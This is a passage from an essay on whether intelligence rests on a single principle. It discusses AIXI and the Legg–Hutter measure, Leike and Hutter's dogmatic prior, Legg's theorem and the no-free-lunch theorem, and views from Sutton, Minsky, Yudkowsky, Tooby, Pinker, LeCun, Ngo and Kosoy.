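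Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence. They collected informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ[μ in E] 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to choose actions, and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program for it, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to success in simpler environments. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

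The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it succeeds only at chess, which is complex enough that the measure gives it little weight. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue. Remembering two steps instead of one raises its score, and planning ahead raises it further. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

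According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward if simple environments are more likely in the way the formula assumes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI would have to learn about our particular world on the road, while Google's self-driving system starts with that knowledge.

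### An ideal that no machine can carry out

Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable. Finding out which programs fit the data requires running them, and some run forever without printing the next bit. Turing showed that no general test can identify such programs. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards its true value, but there is no way to tell how close the estimate is.

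Hutter's answer was a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. He proved that it is at least as good, in a sense he defines, as any other agent within those limits. But its running time is of the order of t × 2^l, so nobody could ever run it on an interesting problem. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l has 302 digits.

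Legg and Hutter also reply that a definition doesn't have to be practical. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept properly and then look for good tests.

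This is a good defence of a definition, and Turing's unbounded tape isn't practical either. It also fits Hutter's stated aim. He says unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has specified exactly what the driving problem is. He proposed AIXI to specify such problems. He concedes in his slides that researchers have not found a computationally efficient theory of intelligence. Of the four senses of "principle", he therefore claims to have found the definition and the ideal standard, and he leaves the buildable algorithm open.

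### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it is for. "Print 01 over and over" might take 5 bits on one universal machine and 50 on another. This matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program. Changing machines therefore changes Kolmogorov complexities, and the limit on the number of mistakes, by no more than a constant.

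Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed universal machines that make it behave absurdly. In their main example, they take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and choose a universal machine that gives a great deal of weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule. If the agent ever breaks it, the reward is 0 forever. They call this the dogmatic prior, because the agent keeps to an arbitrary rule to avoid that punishment.

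Suppose, for example, that rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and that the nasty world has 91% of the weight. Breaking the rule then leads to hell with a probability of 91%, so it is worth at most 0.09. If AIXI expects obeying to be worth more than 0.1, it obeys. An obedient agent has exactly the same experiences in the nasty world as in the ordinary ones, so AIXI never gets evidence that the threat is empty, and the nasty world's weight stays at 91%.

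A pure predictor avoids this trap because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but not those of actions it never tries.

The consequences for the Legg–Hutter measure are severe. A badly chosen machine can bring AIXI's score on a fixed measure arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing the machine behind the measure instead can give a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible score. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can even predict worse than a coin toss, getting only one bit in three right.

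Leike and Hutter also rebutted an older defence of AIXI. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He and Leike showed that this is true of every agent, because for any behaviour there is a computable environment that rewards it and punishes the alternative.

Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine, which we would need in order to rule out the bad machines as contrived. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Judging by their figures, it probably wouldn't help much either. For the threshold of 0.1 used above, programs for the ordinary machine need only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the length of the translation program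 grows with the complexity of the rule, so it would be short for a rule as simple as "do nothing".

Another response is to make the agent explore more, as a variant of AIXI called BayesExp does. In the long run, its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine is used. But to achieve this, it has to take actions whose expected results are extremely bad or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since anything it does there is optimal.

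Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent and then describes the dogmatic prior. This puts AIXI in a weaker position than computability. Changing the universal machine does not change which functions are computable, but it can turn AIXI from the most intelligent agent into one of the least intelligent. The formula seems to also need an account of which worlds an agent should take seriously before it has seen any of them.

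### Legg's theorem

No computable method can be both nearly as general as the ideal and just as elegant, at least in one exact sense. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved this while working with Hutter, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

A predictor, for Legg, is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always answers 0 or 1. It *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes no more mistakes from some point on. The theorem is:

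There is a constant c such that, for every n, any predictor that can learn to predict every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity n or less has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than n − c.

The constant depends on the reference machine but not on n or on the predictor. It hardly matters for large n, so a predictor that can handle everything up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex.

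The proof shows how to build, for any predictor, an infinite sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs when given all the earlier bits. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…

A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a fixed instruction, c bits long, to flip the predictor's answers. So a predictor of complexity k fails on some sequence of complexity at most k + c. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so k + c is greater than n. Turing's proof about the halting problem also builds something that does the opposite of what a program predicts.

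Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every sequence up to complexity n, so the limit is nearly exact. The predictor contains the number of programs up to n bits long that print forever, which it uses to determine when to stop waiting for the others.

The theorem rules out a short computable program that can learn everything. More time, memory or data would not help, because the proof doesn't depend on how much of them the predictor has. The result carries over to agents, since an agent that seeks reward has to predict which actions will bring it. Legg also proved that every consistent formal system able to express statements about predictors has a complexity limit. For any complexity above that limit, one cannot prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. He put the limit at around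 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine, and concluded that beyond it the search for very general predictors has to be mainly experimental.

But the sequences that defeat simple predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one short, fixed program learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. It is hard to think of a pattern in nature that would take longer than that, so a simple algorithm might learn any pattern that a person or a robot will ever meet. Legg's example is no use in practice, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After only 100 bits of data, that would take about 10^60 steps. The theorem leaves open whether a simple and general algorithm could also be fast enough to be practical.

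A complex predictor can still be small enough to build. One that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity needs roughly a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs on a phone. A short program can also produce a complex predictor if it has complex data. A large language model can fill many gigabytes, but the program that trains it is fairly short, and most of the model's complexity comes from the text it trained on. Legg's theorem is therefore compatible with a simple principle of intelligence, as long as the simplicity is in the training method and not in the trained system.

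### Approximations

Researchers have built rough versions of AIXI. One replaces the list of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that use only recent history, and replaces exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures. This agent has real generality, though only over very small worlds. Hutter's slides show it learning tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, Pac-Man and several small mazes and puzzles, in some cases over a million cycles, with no built-in knowledge of any of them.

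In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs for universal Turing machines, hoping the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. Their results suggested that networks can learn quite general prediction strategies from such data.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models already do something similar. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not. The digits of π illustrate the difference. A predictor that only tracks statistics could do no better than chance on them, since each digit seems to turn up about a tenth of the time, but Solomonoff induction would find the short program that generates them and then predict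 every further digit.

Legg's theorem makes this dispute harder to settle. Every computable predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself, so every approximation to Solomonoff induction is incomplete. Calling a language model such an approximation is therefore not very informative without specifying which patterns the model can learn and how much data it needs to learn them.

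### The bitter lesson

Legg expected progress to come from experiments, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the experiments have had a clear result. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

His first case is chess. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, except that its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition systems, which did more computation, beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human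 vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced programs that researchers wrote to find edges and simple solid shapes.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. The computing power available is more or less fixed over the few years of a research project, so researchers get better results by building in what they know about a problem, which they also find satisfying. Over a longer period the price falls enormously, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use the extra power. He names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system in response to data or experience.

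The essay also bears on what kind of principle we could hope to find. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the methods that can discover such things. This agrees with Legg's theorem, in which a powerful predictor has to be complex but the process that produces it need not be.

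But the lesson is incomplete as a statement of the principle of intelligence. Legg's program that runs all other programs is perfectly general and could use any amount of computing power, but it would never make useful progress. General methods differ in how quickly they improve with more computation, and some improve far too slowly to be useful. Sutton's history records the methods that worked but doesn't explain how to recognise them beforehand. People had to invent them, and even the networks that won in computer vision had some human ideas in their design, such as treating an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. So one could accept everything in the essay and still think, as Sutskever does, that there is a much better general method left to discover.

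Sutton himself doesn't believe that language models are the answer. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he adopted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this standard, he said, language models lack something essential, because they learn what a person would say next, while an animal learns what will happen next and whether it was good or bad. He thought that language models might become another example for his essay. They use vast amounts of both computation and human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

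Sutton also said that the field has few automatic methods for transferring what a system learns in one situation to others. This is close to Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly. Sutton thus treats the outline of the principle, an agent that learns from experience to achieve goals, as known, but accepts that an important part of the algorithm is missing.

### Intelligence as prediction

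Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is much more favourable to language models. In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that intelligence is prediction. He makes the claim in its most general form in the seventh chapter, *Ourselves*, which is on Antikythera's website: "Prediction underlies intelligence at every scale." If he is right, a network that learns to predict text is doing on a small scale what all intelligent things do.

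He starts with bacteria, which have to anticipate events inside and outside the cell to survive. Single neurons and the cortex also seem to predict sequences. Prediction in the cortex would explain why feedback connections dominate it, even in areas that only process vision. To predict a sequence, a system has to carry information forward from one moment to the next. He considers even recognising an object a kind of prediction, because seeing that something is a banana means predicting that it will still be a banana when it turns round, or when one looks away and back.

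His account of eye movements shows how he derives action from prediction. He simplifies the brain to two regions, a visual cortex that predicts what the eyes will see and a motor region that predicts how the eye muscles will respond to its signals. The visual cortex can predict better with information about where the eyes are about to move, and the motor region can do so with information about where something interesting is. Each region therefore learns to use whatever is useful from the other, without either controlling the other.

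If this is right, signals about movement should travel from motor regions to the rest of the brain, and they do. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz suspected this in the nineteenth century. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes normally, but it seems to jump when they press gently on an eyelid with a finger. Helmholtz reasoned that the visual system normally receives a signal about each eye movement and corrects for it, and that the finger produces no such signal. The physiologist Charles Sherrington cast doubt on the idea in 1900, but later recordings found such signals for many kinds of movement in many species.

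These signals fit the thesis but are weak evidence for it. Helmholtz expected them without believing that everything in the brain is prediction, and an engineer designing a camera to stay steady while moving might include the same signal. Better evidence would be an observation that the thesis leads us to expect and its rivals do not.

Predicting is also different from choosing. One part of AIXI's formula gives the probability of each future, and another picks the action that leads to the most reward. Without rewards, AIXI could still forecast very well, but it would have no reason to choose one action over another. Agüera y Arcas combines predicting and choosing by treating an action as something that the brain predicts about itself. But then the predictions must include the goals, and how they got there still needs explaining. Sutton's objection to language models is similar, since a system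 can be very good at predicting what people write without having any goal for what happens.

Legg agreed that prediction is central to reward-seeking, which supports Agüera y Arcas's thesis that intelligence is prediction. But he also proved that no simple program predicts everything, and good predictors differ in which patterns they can learn and how quickly. If both bacteria and physicists predict, the difference between them must lie in what they can predict. The thesis identifies the task, much as "calculating is following rules" did before 1936, but leaves open which methods of prediction are general and fast enough.

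The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a more ambitious theory in the same spirit. Friston holds that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as though it were minimising a quantity called free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising its sensory inputs are, given its model of the world. It can do this by improving the model or by acting so that its inputs match the model better. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), minimising free energy favours actions that lead to highly predictable states. This seems to imply that a creature following the principle would sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising ever happens. Defenders reply that a human being's model includes food, light and company, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. This reply works, but it leaves the model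 to explain most of the behaviour, and with a suitable model almost any behaviour counts as minimising surprise. The main objection to the principle is that it excludes too little. Critics complain that one can describe a thermostat or even a stone in the same terms, so the principle cannot explain why people are intelligent and stones are not.

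## The view that there is no single principle

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, thought it was a mistake to look for one principle. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick". He argues that people have many methods, none of them perfect, and switch to another when one fails. Other writers have reached much the same conclusion by arguing from evolution, mathematics and the meaning of the word "intelligence".

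### Many imperfect methods

Minsky came to this view partly by trying to make a robot see. In the 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert began building robots with eyes and hands, a project Minsky (1996) describes in *Smart Machines*. One researcher wrote a program that looked for an object's edges and pieced them together, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another tried to find whole surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. The group eventually installed several methods together, which made the robot more robust, though never really reliable.

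Human vision seems to work in a similar way. *Resourcefulness* (Minsky, 2005) lists about a dozen ways to judge distance. A cup that fills as much of your view as your outstretched hand is within reach. An object that partly covers another is closer. Distant things look hazier, and nearby things seem to move faster. People can also use the focus of their eyes and the difference between the two eyes' images. Each method often fails. Focusing works only at short range, for example, and some people can't compare the two images. Yet people make hundreds of these judgments in almost every waking minute and rarely fall down the stairs.

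Minsky concluded that the brain works by hundreds or perhaps thousands of principles. He called each part of the brain a kludge, an engineer's word for a makeshift fix, and pointed to the hundreds of different parts that neuroscientists list. He accused psychologists of "physics envy" because they hoped to explain the mind with a few powerful ideas, as Newton explained mechanics with three laws of motion. *Examining the Society of Mind*, an overview of his theory, notes that he did without a universal method of inference, an all-purpose way to represent knowledge and a unifying mathematical theory.

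Minsky drew a different lesson from the precedent of computation. René Descartes had argued in 1637 that no machine could be as resourceful as a person, because a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. Minsky replied that Turing's universal machine had removed this limit. He saw universality as a way to fit very many methods into one machine. He thought intelligence consisted of those methods, which someone still had to supply.

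The later history of computer vision, one of Sutton's examples, counts against part of this view. A single training procedure can give a neural network detectors for edges, textures and shapes, and determine how much weight each should get. So a mind could be as varied as Minsky says even if a simple process produces that variety. Minsky would probably have denied that people learn by one process. He thought a typical brain centre has several learning mechanisms from birth, and he listed many ways of learning, such as adding rules, finding better search techniques, making analogies and suppressing past mistakes. But his list is mostly of things that people learn, and one procedure might be able to learn them all.

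### Parts that need one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected even to the idea that one process could produce the variety. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Minsky emphasised that one method can stand in for another, whereas Yudkowsky focused on how the parts of a mind depend on each other. He compares them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the other organs, so a person dies without it. Many parts of the mind similarly serve other parts and have no use by themselves. He divides intelligence into five levels (code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and argues that human thinking relies heavily on machinery that first evolved for seeing and hearing.

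His main support comes from the theory of evolution. Suppose an eye needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each occurs in a fifth of the population. The chance that someone has all five is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3125

so a sixth gene that is useful only to people with complete eyes would almost never be useful. Natural selection can't plan ahead. It can build on a part only after that part has become common, which means that the part must already have been useful for some other reason. Yudkowsky infers that general intelligence came late, on top of a large stock of complicated machinery, and that nothing pushed the design towards simplicity.

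Yudkowsky also accuses AI researchers of physics envy. He says you can't learn how to build a mind from Turing's theory, just as you can't learn how to build a bicycle from quantum electrodynamics, one of the elegant theories on Hutter's list. Someone who knows that a bicycle consists of atoms still has to work out which atoms to use and where to put them. He thinks physics envy has also made researchers wasteful. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO used rules of thumb that could modify themselves, with impressive though disputed results, but hardly anyone reused the idea. Yudkowsky thinks researchers treated it as a failed guess about the essence of intelligence, when they could have kept it as a useful part.

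The argument from evolution explains why human minds would be complicated, but it doesn't show that a designed mind has to be. Yudkowsky himself says that engineers can plan ahead and add several parts at once, which natural selection can't. He claims only that an early AI could be primitive without being simple. He also grants that complexity alone doesn't make a system intelligent, since it needs the right parts doing the right things. He wrote that "genericity is not the same as generality", meaning that being able to train a neural network on almost any problem doesn't make the network a general mind. In 2002 a trained network usually did one job, but a single language model now does a great many, so the distinction is harder to draw.

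### The iron law of intelligence

John Tooby, an anthropologist who helped to found evolutionary psychology, went further and argued that a general algorithm is impossible. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) states the law as "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concludes that there is no master algorithm to discover, and that intelligence won't simply appear when computers have enough transistors.

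Tooby's reason is that the universe is vast and brains are tiny. Evolution therefore selected tricks that fit into a brain and still lead to many correct conclusions. A trick can do this only by ignoring nearly everything, so it misleads when the ignored facts matter. One such trick, a program for avoiding contagion, might make someone refuse a cup that once held something disgusting, however often it has been washed. Tooby calls such programs idiot savants. Intelligence grows as evolution or engineers add more of them, each for its own subject, such as the movement of objects or the expressions on faces. These additions reduce the range of problems that the whole collection handles badly, but never eliminate it.

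A collection like this needs a lot of coordination. Something has to choose which programs to use on which problems, translate between their different forms of data, and settle conflicts between them. Tooby, for example, was once halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety. He says natural selection solved these coordination problems by testing whole bundles of programs for their effect on behaviour, generation after generation.

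That can't be the full explanation, because people also choose sensible methods for problems that none of their ancestors faced. Someone debugging software has to decide whether to reason about causes, look for a familiar pattern or guess what the programmer intended. If people can learn to make such choices in almost any subject, the mechanism that makes them is a candidate for the general principle that Tooby rules out. Minsky's theory has the same gap. He suggests that the brain links different descriptions of one thing so that it can switch between them quickly. This explains the speed of switching better than how people know which description to trust.

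Taken literally, the iron law is also too strong. Learning to read doesn't make people noticeably worse at judging distances, and a mind can leave a program switched off when it would mislead. Tooby gives no proof of the law, but it resembles a theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that no learning method beats any other on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible problems. He and William Macready published a version for search methods in 1997.

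Suppose there are only three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, each labelled "yes" if it is edible and "no" if it isn't. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Two learners learn the labels of A and B and have to guess the label of C. One always guesses that C has the same label as B, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| World | A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
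| 1 | yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| 4 | yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| 6 | no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| 7 | no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| 8 | no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each is right in four worlds out of eight. No cleverer learner can improve on this. Suppose A and B are both edible, so that only worlds 1 and 2 are left. If the learner then says "yes" with probability p, it is right with probability p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2, and the average is

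(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever p is. The other three combinations of labels for A and B work in the same way.

More data doesn't help either. If the learner has seen m of n kinds of mushroom, 2^(n − m) worlds fit what it has seen. Any given unseen mushroom is edible in exactly half of them. A learner that beats chance in some of these worlds must therefore do worse than chance in others, which is an exact form of the iron law.

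The usual reply is that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible worlds. The theorem gives every world the same weight, and almost all of them are chaotic. For example, 100 kinds of mushroom have 2^100 possible lists of labels, but there are fewer than 2^80 programs shorter than 80 bits. So fewer than one list in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list. The rest have almost no pattern to learn. Nothing could evolve in such a world, and nobody would need to build a learner for one.

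Some learners are better than others if the possible worlds aren't all equally likely. Suppose world 1 is four times as likely as world 2, because edible mushrooms tend to occur together. After seeing two edible ones, the learner that guesses "yes" is right four times out of five. Solomonoff induction also gives worlds unequal weights, so the theorem isn't an objection to it. Legg's theorem is harder to answer, because it involves no averaging and concerns only sequences that a program can produce.

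But the reply shows only that a learner with the right assumptions can do well in our world. It doesn't identify those assumptions or show whether the same ones work everywhere. Anyone who believes in a general principle has to claim that one fairly small set of assumptions works for mushrooms, grammar, chess and physics. That may be true, since most things stay roughly the same from one moment to the next, large things consist of smaller ones, and causes usually act on what is near them. Tooby would answer that these assumptions are too weak to be much use, and that the good tricks are specific to faces or falling rocks. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favor either view, and assuming that the world is simple doesn't decide between them either, given Leike and Hutter's results about the choice of machine.

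### Relative to a goal and an environment

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the concept of general intelligence is confused. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is smart under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. Since someone or something has to build in the goal, and no physical system can foresee everything, he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects better and better gadgets rather than a "wonder algorithm", and sees no need for the best driving program to be good at babysitting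 too.

The definition is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but they combined all the environments into a single score. Pinker writes that no logician has ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, but Hutter did so more than twenty years earlier. Pinker could reply that Leike and Hutter have since shown how much AIXI's rank depends on which environments get the most weight. That would be a good reply, but it wouldn't show that every goal needs a separate intelligence. AIXI needs no new formula when the rewards change, because the part that predicts and the part that plans stay the same.

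Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If nothing else, such an AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.

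Pinker was not persuaded by Aaronson's example of an AI that thinks like Einstein but faster. He wrote that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, and thought that only a world government could save humanity. Speed also matters less than it seems to. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their length, so a blind search that runs a thousand times faster gets through theories only about ten bits longer in the same time (2^10 is about a thousand). Scientists would still have to wait for experiments too. Aaronson answered, correctly, that his imagined AI doesn't search blindly, because it has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts in addition to its speed. But we could build an intelligent machine by copying a brain neuron by neuron, without discovering any principle, so the example is better evidence that superhuman AI is possible than that intelligence is one thing.

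A friend of Aaronson's then asked about *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Pinker answered, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that *g* is like a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can fly, lift great weights and see through walls, but each ability relies on its own technology rather than on a single thing called "superpower".

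Aaronson replied with a comparison to computers, which people use to talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. Someone in the nineteenth century who heard about such a device might have doubted that one machine could do such different things, and this mistaken objection would have seemed sensible.

The best argument from the precedent of computation against the view that there is no single principle is probably that a list of abilities can look miscellaneous and still have one idea behind it. But some lists, such as Superman's powers, really are miscellaneous, and one can't tell which kind a list is by reading it. Universality also explained only why one machine could do all those jobs. People still had to write a separate program for each, and Aaronson grants that the sceptic would have been right to warn engineers how hard even one of them would be.

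### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the usual proof that general intelligence exists, which is that humans have it. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that his colleagues therefore preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". Later that year, on a podcast covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's impression of being general is an illusion.

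LeCun's favourite example is chess. He says people are terrible at it because they have too little memory and are too slow to explore the tree of possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the point. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, is good only by comparison with other people, since programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. Some animals find their way by echoes, which humans can't do at a high level. According to the paper, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can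 deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is true, but most of the problems outside the sliver are like the chaotic worlds of the no-free-lunch theorem, and failing at those is no great limitation. Chess is a better example of a human limitation, because it has plenty of structure and people still play it badly, but it shows a limit on how well people perform more than on what they can learn. Carlsen did learn chess, and humans have learned a great many other things that evolution can't have prepared them for.

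The paper also argues for specialisation in machines. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets next to nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. AlphaFold, for instance, made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues advise against using the same AI for that work and for folding laundry.

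The no-free-lunch theorem has nothing to do with energy, although the paper presents the energy argument as another way of putting it. The energy argument works only if the tasks have little in common. Someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in cooking, carpentry and astronomy. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks helps when they share an underlying structure and hurts when they compete for a network's capacity. How much specialisation helps therefore depends on how much structure useful tasks share, which the theorem leaves open.

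LeCun and his co-authors don't reject Sutton's bitter lesson. They expect researchers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Many people would call such a system generally intelligent, so the dispute is partly about the word. The paper rejects the idea of one architecture for everything, but it recommends very broad methods. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. It works on any data with usable structure. On the podcast, LeCun said that intelligence comes down to predicting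 the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which is at least the outline of a principle. He denies that any mind is good at everything, but all good minds could still work in a similar way.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in 2018 that people disagree about these questions partly because they expect different kinds of theory. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness, and thinks it is more like fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Thick fur, for example, makes an animal fitter in Norway and less fit in Egypt. A full account of an animal's fitness would have to describe its genes, its body and everything around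 it, so further research will not produce a simple formula.

He was trying to explain this intuition more than prove it. His main evidence was that human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He granted that humans do well in many situations they didn't evolve for, which might suggest a simple principle, but he replied that animals sometimes thrive in new habitats too, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula. He put the burden of proof on the other side, since most things don't have an exact theory. In his view, AIXI is no more a simple theory of intelligence than physics is a simple theory of biology.

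Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, replied that fitness is a poor example of something without a theory. It means the expected number of descendants, and biologists regularly use it in mathematical models. One well-known result, the Price equation, shows what they can do with it. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it says that

change in the average of a trait = covariance of fitness and the trait / average fitness

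Suppose half the lizards on an island have legs 10 mm long and leave one offspring each, and the other half have legs 12 mm long and leave three. The covariance between leg length and number of offspring is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so average leg length should increase by 0.5 mm. The average does increase by that much, from 11 mm to 46/4 = 11.5 mm. The equation holds for any trait of any species, but it doesn't explain why long legs are useful on this island.

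Kosoy made the same distinction by comparing minds to continents. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but we can expect a fairly simple theory of planets that describes which shapes continents can have. A particular brain is like Africa, and a theory of intelligence is like the theory of planets, because it would describe all possible minds. She also argued that such a theory must exist because intelligence includes the rules by which people find the right physics, which makes it even more fundamental than physics. This argument is less convincing, because the rules might be simple only for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, as in Solomonoff induction, and become complicated for anything that has to finish its calculations.

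Another participant raised that worry with an example from computing. The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and much more complicated ones take about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, these come to about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. Better algorithms don't get simpler, and the same may be true of intelligence. Kosoy answered that either a fairly simple method comes as close as one likes to the best possible speed, or methods get more complicated without end as they get faster, and good ones are extremely hard to find. In both cases, she expects a theory that people can understand and that shows how intelligence depends on program length and available computing power.

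Her second possibility is that there is a general theory of intelligence, and it implies that no simple algorithm is very intelligent. This would support much of Minsky and Yudkowsky's view.

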